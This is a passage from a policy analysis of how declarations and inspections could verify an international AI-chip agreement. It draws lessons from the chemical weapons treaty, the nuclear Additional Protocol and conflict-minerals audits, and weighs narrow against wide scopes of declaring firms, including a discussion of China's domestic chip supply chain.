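The CWC is the best example of a declaration duty that reached ordinary industry. Its three schedules list specific chemicals, from nerve agents in Schedule 1 to bulk industrial chemicals in Schedule 3. It also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making weapons. A site has to declare if it makes more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals a year, or if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes a year of one that contains phosphorus,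 sulphur or fluorine. Routine inspections cover only sites that make more than 200 tonnes in total.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the treaty. The table uses figures for 2024 from OPCW (2025).

| Kind of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18 |
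| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 8 |

The other facilities make up 84 percent of the declared sites. Inspecting them took half of the OPCW's industry inspector-days, yet the OPCW reached only 3 percent of them in a year. At that pace, inspectors would visit the average plant once every 32 years.

Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" at any of the 200 industrial sites they visited, although 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. They recommended fuller declarations after 108 visits. Three visits to other chemical plants were wasted because mistakes in the declarations had led to the listing of sites that were not open to inspection.

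Questioning by a dedicated OPCW team since 2014 has exposed serious gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. Syria has amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and activities with six undeclared warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team raised were still open.

The 4,617 declarations may still be useful even if inspectors find no violations. They may deter violations, and a list of ordinary plants gives inspectors somewhere to start if they receive a tip. But when a treaty adds thousands of low-risk sites, either inspectors spend less time at the risky ones or the added sites go almost unvisited.

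A narrow chip agreement would not have this problem. At eight inspector-days a visit, inspecting 110 outer-edge sites once a year would take about 900 inspector-days, or 40 percent of what the OPCW uses each year for industry inspections. Inspecting all 820 assembly and test sites in SEMI's database would take about 6,600, three times the OPCW's total for industry.

### When honest reports disagree

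Declarations become useful when inspectors compare them, and each comparison can go wrong even if both firms are honest. The expected number of false alarms in a year is:

*false alarms = pairs of declarants × reports per year × chance that an honest pair disagrees*

The first term depends on how many declared partners a new firm trades with. A film maker with a dozen customers adds a dozen pairs. If every firm in one layer supplied every firm in the next, the number of pairs would be the number of firms in the first layer times the number in the second.

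In an invented example, eight substrate makers each supply five packaging plants, forming 40 pairs. With quarterly reports, inspectors make 160 comparisons a year. If honest pairs disagree 5 percent of the time, 8 of these comparisons will be false alarms. The agreement then adds 19 rack builders, each of which delivers to 20 declared data centers. They form another 380 pairs, which add 1,520 comparisons and 76 false alarms a year. Added declarants have roughly tripled, from 8 to 27, while false alarms have risen from 8 to 84. If each false alarm took two inspectors five days to clear up, the 84 would take 840 inspector-days, almost as many as visiting all 110 outer-edge sites.

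The result depends heavily on how often honest reports disagree:

| Chance that an honest pair disagrees | False alarms a year, substrate makers only | With rack builders added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (a limit of three standard errors) | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5% | 8 | 84 |
| 70% (the chemical treaty's record) | 112 | 1,176 |

The last row has a real precedent in the CWC, whose members report how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they exported to and imported from every other member. For 2023 they declared 1,613 transfers, 807 of them above the reporting threshold. The two governments' figures disagreed in 567 of the 807 (70 percent), involving 89 countries.

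The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two kinds of mismatch: either the exporter declares a shipment and the importer doesn't, or both declare it but their figures differ by more than the threshold. For 2019 the figures disagreed in 581 of 817 transfers, or 71 percent. The OPCW has made almost no headway on the mismatches in four years, although it follows them up with governments and OPCW (2022) includes guidance and a standard form for explaining them.

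OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration* (2017) found that the most common causes of mismatches between countries' declarations were differences in how countries apply the treaty's rules and collect the data. One country may ask importers while its neighbour uses customs records. One may report the weight of a whole drum of a mixture, and another only the listed chemical in it. If a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporting and importing countries may record it in different years. Some governments also report late. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 that submitted annual declarations met the deadline.

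Collecting the national totals, which often fail to match, also takes a lot of work. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, 66 of them declared ordinary organic chemical production, and inspectors visited three such sites. Another 253 reported quantities so small that they were needed only to complete the national totals.

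High error rates also make a mismatch less informative. In the earlier invented example, inspectors thought there was a 10 percent chance that a plant was cheating, and a cheating plant's figures disagreed with an independent supplier's 90 percent of the time. If honest pairs disagree 5 percent of the time, a mismatch raises the inspectors' estimate to 67 percent. If honest pairs disagree 70 percent of the time, it raises the estimate only to 12.5 percent. A state hiding chips could then blame the gap on its paperwork, and inspectors would have little reason to doubt it.

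The CWC does much better with its most dangerous chemicals. Governments have to announce every transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical in advance, however small. They declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the receiver had notified and declared 28 of them. Advance notice probably explains part of the difference, because both sides agree on the details before anything moves. The small number of shipments must also help.

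Chips should end up closer to Schedule 1 than to Schedule 3. They come in whole units, and a firm can report each delivery separately instead of passing it to a ministry that adds it to a national total, so inspectors could trace a mismatch to one shipment. But chips have their own version of the mixture problem. A country that imports 100 eight-GPU servers has imported 800 accelerators, but a customs office may record 100 computers. Before the first report, an agreement would have to fix the unit, the date that counts and the source of the data, rather than leave them to national practice.

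### Asking only one side

The Additional Protocol deals with mismatches by requiring fewer comparisons. It was created because inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme at sites outside IAEA safeguards, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The protocol therefore requires declarations about more than nuclear material.

Its Annex I lists activities such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, zirconium tubes, reactor control rods and nuclear-grade graphite. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement 0694-0135*, American companies that do this work must report each year their name and location, a short description of the operation, its estimated capacity and its production. Exporters of equipment listed in Annex II must report what they sent, how much, when, and where the buyer will use it, within 15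 days of the end of each quarter. Importers report only if the IAEA asks.

The IAEA can then check a shipment when something looks odd, without reconciling thousands of routine entries. If a question remains, it can request a visit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear sites, explains that such visits either test whether a declaration is correct and complete or resolve an inconsistency. But a government asked for an import record learns which shipment interests the inspectors and can prepare its answer.

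The value of the reports is harder to judge. A state with no declared enrichment plant that made thousands of rotor tubes would have to explain why, and before the protocol the IAEA had no routine way to learn about the tubes. The reports take 920 hours a year for the whole United States, so they wouldn't have to lead to many discoveries to be worthwhile. But the American figure is a poor guide to other countries, because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state and its version of the protocol has a national security exclusion. If a chip agreement had the same exclusion, governments could use it to leave out the accelerators that matter most.

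The protocol's list also shows how a treaty can name an ordinary material without involving everyone who sells it, since it covers nuclear-grade graphite but not the graphite in pencils. Substrates for packages with HBM are a similarly specific category, but insulating film is not.

### What rivals could read in the figures

If a substrate maker reported only its total output, it would reveal little that investors couldn't guess, but a breakdown by customer and part number would be valuable to almost everyone in the industry. AMD could follow Nvidia's production quarter by quarter. Rising volumes of a new part number would reveal a product months before its launch. Chip designers would see which customers their supplier favours in a shortage, which would be important to Google, Amazon and Nvidia while they compete for the same glass cloth. Traders could estimate a company's sales before it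 published them.

Governments would also be interested, because a list of who supplies whom shows which plant a hostile state should cut off, bribe or sabotage to do the most damage to another country's AI industry. The association did not raise confidentiality in its comments on the American rule, but reports under that rule go to BIS, not to an international body that would include both Chinese and American officials.

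Existing treaties limit who can see company data. Under the CWC, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs, and its staff need a security clearance to handle business secrets. American law exempts the data from freedom-of-information requests and punishes officials who disclose it unlawfully. The OPCW seems able to keep a secret when a member insists. One of the eight countries that have declared chemical weapons asked not to be named, and the OPCW's annual report still refers to it only as "a State Party".

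The Additional Protocol has similar rules for visits. Hosts can remove papers, cover displays and log off computers before inspectors enter. The United States can refuse individual inspectors, and the IAEA can lift an inspector's immunity so that a court can deal with a leak. Inspections at a test house would need much the same arrangements.

But the main protection in both treaties is that they collect little customer data. The Annex I report covers production and doesn't name buyers. CWC trade figures are national totals by country. Only the export reports under Annex II identify where a buyer will use the goods. A chip agreement would need customer-level figures for every substrate delivery to be matched, which is information the OPCW and the IAEA mostly haven't had to protect.

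Combining several companies' figures, the usual way to publish sensitive data, doesn't work in an industry this concentrated. A national total for Japanese insulating film is practically Ajinomoto's output. If South Korea published its substrate exports for AI accelerators, Samsung Electro-Mechanics' customers could estimate the company's sales fairly well. The verifying body could publish world totals for finished accelerators, since many designs and several packagers contribute to them, and keep figures from further up the supply chain confidential. Even then, a company could subtract its own output from the total to learn its competitors' combined output, so the body would have to delay or round the totals.

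## Where the line could be drawn

Negotiators who want some of these cross-checks without all the paperwork could draw the line in at least five places. Each scope in the table includes everything in the rows above it. The company counts leave out China and any firm that would report anyway because it runs a core plant.

| Scope | Firms it adds | New companies | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core plants only | Logic fabs, HBM plants, advanced packaging plants | 0 | 0 |
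| Plus independent final test | KYEC | 1 | 1 |
| Plus tray assemblers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | 3 | 4 |
| Plus substrate and interposer makers | UMC and seven or eight substrate makers | About 9 | About 13 |
| Plus materials suppliers and all system makers | Film and glass-cloth makers, the other board makers, rack and server builders | About 27 | About 40 |

The last step adds twice as many companies as all the other steps combined. Whether any step is worth taking depends on the kinds of cheating it would expose.

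### Four ways to cheat

Suppose data centers register their chips, as the MIRI draft requires, and a cheat wants 30,000 undeclared accelerators a quarter, each with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The chips could come from a fab that under-reports its output, a packaging plant that runs undeclared shifts, a state's separate, secret production chain, or servers diverted after assembly.

The fab would have to hide 60,000 good dies. If it sold them to an honest packaging company, that company would declare more dies than the fab did, and the core plants' reports alone would reveal the lie. This check fails when one company owns both the fab and the packaging line, as TSMC does. An independent test house helps in that case, because it reads the identifier of each die in a package, and identifiers from undeclared wafers would stand out. It can only catch chips it receives, though, and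 a careful cheat wouldn't send the hidden ones out for testing.

The packaging plant with undeclared shifts would need 240,000 extra HBM stacks. TSMC would have to buy them from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, which would report under even the narrowest scope. That scope would therefore already allow one parts balance to be checked against suppliers' delivery figures, and including substrate makers would allow a second.

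The second balance helps less than a fully independent check would, because its errors partly overlap with those of the first. In the invented packaging plant, the substrate balance had a standard error of 20,000 accelerators, and with the limit set at three standard errors, inspectors had a 7 percent chance of noticing 30,000 missing chips. Suppose the HBM balance is equally accurate. If the errors in the two are independent, averaging them cuts the standard error to about 14,000 and raises the chance to 19 percent. However, when a package is ruined, its memory and substrate are often lost together, so the scrap errors overlap. If the scrap errors overlap completely, the chance rises only to 9 percent.

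Substrate counts add more where the HBM count is weak or missing. Samsung makes HBM and packages chips, so its HBM count is no check on its own packaging lines, but a substrate count from a separate supplier such as Ibiden would be. Some accelerators built only to run trained models have no HBM. A plant could also have stocked up on HBM before the agreement began, but it would then need a matching stock of substrates for the right chip design. Serial numbers on substrates would help most, since inspectors could ask about each missing one.

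Diverted servers are a different problem, because every factory may have reported honestly. If 30,000 accelerators went missing in 3,750 eight-GPU servers, comparing the packagers' lists with the data-center register would show which chips were missing but not who had bought them. Declarations from the three tray assemblers would identify the next buyer of chips that go into racks. But smugglers prefer the smaller servers, which many other companies build, and only the widest scope covers those companies.

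A correct register entry may become outdated. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors. The chips then went to China. Smuggling typically starts with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer, so registered chips would need to keep responding to location checks from their declared address.

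| Violation | Core plants only | Plus independent final test | Plus tray assemblers | Plus substrate and interposer makers | Plus materials suppliers and all system makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab under-reports dies | Good chance if another company packages them | Better if fab and packager share an owner | No change | Better, from a second parts count | No change |
| Packager runs undeclared shifts | Some chance, from HBM deliveries | No change | No change | Better, especially with serial numbers | No change |
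| State builds a separate chain | Only if it imports dies or HBM | No change | No change | Slight, while it imports substrates | Slight, while it imports film or cloth |
| Servers diverted after assembly | Shows which chips are missing | No change | Better for racks | No change | Much better, from the buyers of smaller servers |

No declaration scope gives a real chance of detecting a separate national supply chain, which is the violation a rival government would be best placed to commit.

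### China's domestic chain

China comes closest to having such a chain, although it has signed no agreement that the chain could violate. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators and shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC (Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026)). SMIC, the country's largest foundry, makes dies for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecasts that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and finer will be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own fabs.

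A foundry of that size could hide a lot of dies among its other products. Suppose it moved 5 percent of its wafers, or 3,000 a month, to undeclared accelerators. With sixty dies on each wafer and half of them good, it would have 90,000 good dies each month, enough for 45,000 accelerators with two dies each.

The steps after the fab are less of an obstacle for China. People briefed on the matter told Nikkei Asia (*Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*) that the packaging company SJ Semiconductor, with Huawei's help, has developed a viable alternative to TSMC's technology, at about a tenth of TSMC's peak capacity. Asia Times describes Chinese assembly, packaging and test as relatively immune to American technology controls. City News Service reports that Shennan Circuits makes advanced substrates at an estimated unit cost 18 percent below that of Taiwanese leaders such as Unimicron.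 Huazheng makes a substitute for Ajinomoto's film. The GPU designer MetaX claims that its C600 chip already comes from an entirely domestic process (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

Memory is the weak point. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, and the United States has barred SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron from selling it to China since December 2024. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, has sent samples of a recent HBM generation to several chip designers, but only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM output works, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer.

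Part of the older supply came from abroad. In 2025 TechInsights opened several Ascend 910C accelerators and found dies from TSMC and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of HBM (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). As long as Ascend production needs foreign memory, the core plants' declarations can be used to set an upper limit on it. They will no longer provide that limit if CXMT solves its yield problem.

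Declarations from Chinese suppliers would add little independent evidence. Huawei's investment arms back more than 60 semiconductor companies, including the packaging-materials maker HHCK, according to a Nikkei report cited by TrendForce. The memory maker Fujian Jinhua sells about 90 percent of its output to Huawei, and another, SwaySure, has state funding and reportedly Huawei's support. Suppliers without such ties still answer to the government that would be running the secret supply chain. Matching reports from ten Chinese firms might therefore be no stronger evidence than a report from one. Foreign-owned plants are a partial exception. Samsung and SK Hynix run some of their largest memory plants in China, and the Austrian firm AT&S makes substrates there, so their head offices could compare the Chinese figures with their own accounts.

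A secret production chain would report nothing, so inspectors would have to find it by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. They expect this to remain true for some years, and they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips to make it last longer. Equipment makers are outside all five scopes, though the MIRI draft's "key inputs" include lithography machines. Tracking equipment would help at least until Chinese companies can build their own.

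### The case for few declarants

Harack, Trager and colleagues make the most general argument for a narrow scope in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argue that strictly governing even one part of the AI value chain can be useful, because it changes the problem for everyone further along. Their least speculative example is control of AI hardware and the technology for making it, which determines who can reach a given level of capability.

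Applied to chip factories, the argument is that if inspectors watched every leading-edge fab and packaging line so closely that no die could leave uncounted, they would learn nothing new from a substrate maker's report. By this argument, an inspectorate would do better to put people and cameras in those few plants than to spread them over 110 outer-edge sites. It would also face fewer of the false alarms that the chemical treaty's trade figures often produce.

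The "value chain" in the Oxford report runs from chips to training and then to the use of AI models. The report supports controlling chips as one layer of that chain, but it doesn't show that a partial count of chips is enough. Harack and colleagues also point out that each later stage offers a chance to check what happened in an earlier one, which is an argument for having more companies make declarations.

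Time pressure also favours a short list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the period in which chip manufacturing is concentrated enough for hardware controls to work is getting shorter. An agreement that began with the core plants could start counting chips before its drafters had agreed on who qualifies as a server maker. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest that, for data centers, states could begin with the most advanced chips and broaden the rules later.

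### The case for many

Because TSMC does so much of the core work itself, a narrow scope depends heavily on the three memory makers' delivery records, or on inspectors inside TSMC. Including a substrate maker and a test house would mean a cheat had to persuade two more companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that production tracking is technically sufficient, but they assume that each country's enforcement works and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's. A second and third count from another country would be worth having for that check.

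How much certainty an agreement needs is a political choice. Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof system that covers 80 percent of a state's computing hardware and ask how much the other 20 percent should worry its rivals, but they offer no general answer. Twenty percent of the 20.2 million accelerators in Epoch AI's count would be about four million, and no government that feared a secret project would accept a gap that large. A government that mainly wanted to slow an arms race might settle for less certainty, and would have less reason to extend declarations to the outer-edge firms.

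### Duties lighter than a declaration

A lighter alternative to quarterly reports from substrate makers is to have their customers report instead. The packaging plant would list the substrates it received, by supplier and part number, and the substrate maker would file nothing unless inspectors asked. This works if the plant is honest, but a plant that wanted to hide chips would leave some deliveries off its list, and inspectors who sampled from that list would not find them.

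They would have to sample from the supplier's records instead, so reporting through the customer works only if suppliers also keep records for inspection. Suppose that inspectors ask a substrate maker for everything it sent to one plant in three randomly chosen weeks of a 13-week quarter. If the hidden deliveries are spread over the whole quarter, they are bound to see some of them. If the plant squeezed all of them into one week, the chance would be 23 percent in the first quarter and about 65 percent after four:

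*1 − (10/13)⁴ ≈ 0.65*

Keeping records costs the supplier very little, and customers' order books stay inside the company. But a firm could rewrite its records before inspectors arrive. To guard against this, it could send the verifying body a hash of its delivery ledger every quarter, computed with a secret random number so that nobody could guess the contents. If inspectors later asked for the ledger, they could recompute the hash and see whether anything had changed. Harack and colleagues treat such a commitment as a separate step, which can come long before the check. A firm could still commit to a false ledger from the start, but it would have to decide to lie before it knew which weeks inspectors would choose.

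Firms could also report only large or unusual orders. Suppliers of insulating film, for example, could file a notice whenever a new customer buys more than a set amount. This would miss a covert plant that bought through an established substrate maker, but qualifying a film takes years, so new customers are rare and each is worth asking about.

The same rule works badly for servers. A threshold of eight servers per buyer would catch an order of 130, but the buyer could avoid it by splitting the order among 17 companies. CNAS notes that a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. That is little compared with the price of a 400,000-dollar server. Server makers would therefore have to list every delivery, or at least keep such a list ready for inspectors.

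### Auditing the smelter

The trade in conflict minerals is a working example of checking a long supply chain at its narrowest point. Armed groups in eastern Congo have partly funded themselves from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. A 2010 American law requires listed companies that need these metals in their products to look into whether they came from Congo or its neighbours. A phone maker can't inspect thousands of small mines, which may be many sales removed from it.

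However, nearly all the ore passes through a few hundred smelters and refiners. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry association, arranges for independent auditors to visit them and publishes the names of those that pass. Manufacturers send their suppliers a standard form asking which smelters their metal came from, the suppliers pass the question on, and the answers come back down the chain. Companies other than the smelters and refiners report through their customers and don't have to admit an auditor.

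The packaging plant is the closest thing to a smelter in the chip industry, because it combines dies, memory and substrates from separate suppliers into one product. This is a fair argument for concentrating inspections there. But smelters are also a natural place to check because once they have melted ore from several mines together, nobody can tell where a particular bar of tin came from. That reason doesn't apply to accelerators, which keep their identifiers after packaging, so test houses and server makers can still check them.

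The mineral scheme also has two gaps that matter for chips. Smelters that don't sell to companies concerned about sourcing have little reason to take part, so auditors may never visit them, just as a secret packaging plant would be on nobody's list. Auditors also rely partly on paperwork that traders prepared before the ore arrived. A customs or parts count from someone outside the plant would guard against that better than a longer audit.

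### What is already public

Some of the figures an inspectorate might demand are already public and free. Companies listed in Taiwan publish their revenue every month, within about ten days of the month's end. These companies include TSMC and UMC, the packager ASE, the tester KYEC, the substrate makers Unimicron and Kinsus, and the server builders Quanta and Wistron. An inspectorate could ask about an unexplained jump at one of them long before the next quarterly declaration.

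Revenue is a poor guide to the number of chips, though, because KYEC earns more when tests take longer and Unimicron earns more when prices rise. At a hypothetical price of 100 dollars each, 30,000 hidden substrates would bring in 3 million dollars a quarter. For a company with quarterly sales of 500 million dollars, that is 0.6 percent, too little for an analyst to notice.

Epoch AI's work comes closest to a public inventory. The estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cited, which traced 78 percent of accelerators to an owner, is already out of date. Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In October Epoch began using customs records to estimate how much computing power each country imports. Understanding AI's *19 charts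 that explain the state of AI* (2026) includes an Epoch estimate that more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

Epoch compares chip sales with CoWoS capacity and with the supply of logic wafers and HBM, allowing for manufacturing delays and changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories (Epoch AI). Together these comparisons amount to a rough material balance for the whole industry.

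Estimates like Epoch AI's can't replace declarations. Its *AI Chip Owners* relies mainly on the revenue chip companies record when they deliver to their immediate customers, some of which are server assemblers rather than the companies that will use the chips. It leaves out smuggled chips and unsold stock, and it identifies the chips' owners but not their locations. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. Even a 5 percent error in a total of 20.2 million accelerators would be about a million accelerators.

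Public figures are weakest for China. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as one group, without naming owners, and other estimates conflict. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to ship 5 million high-end AI chips in 2026, 83 percent more than in 2025, which implies about 2.7 million in 2025. But the 2025 figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) imply about 1.6 million from Chinese suppliers, once Nvidia's and AMD's chips are subtracted from the total of 4 million. The two sources may define "high-end" differently.

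Published estimates also disagree about Nvidia. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, a 34 percent share. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in those months, and Nvidia's chief executive put its share at zero in May. Smuggling, older stock or different definitions could each explain part of the difference. An inspectorate that relied on published estimates would be uncertain about hundreds of thousands of chips in the country where suppliers' declarations would be hardest to trust.
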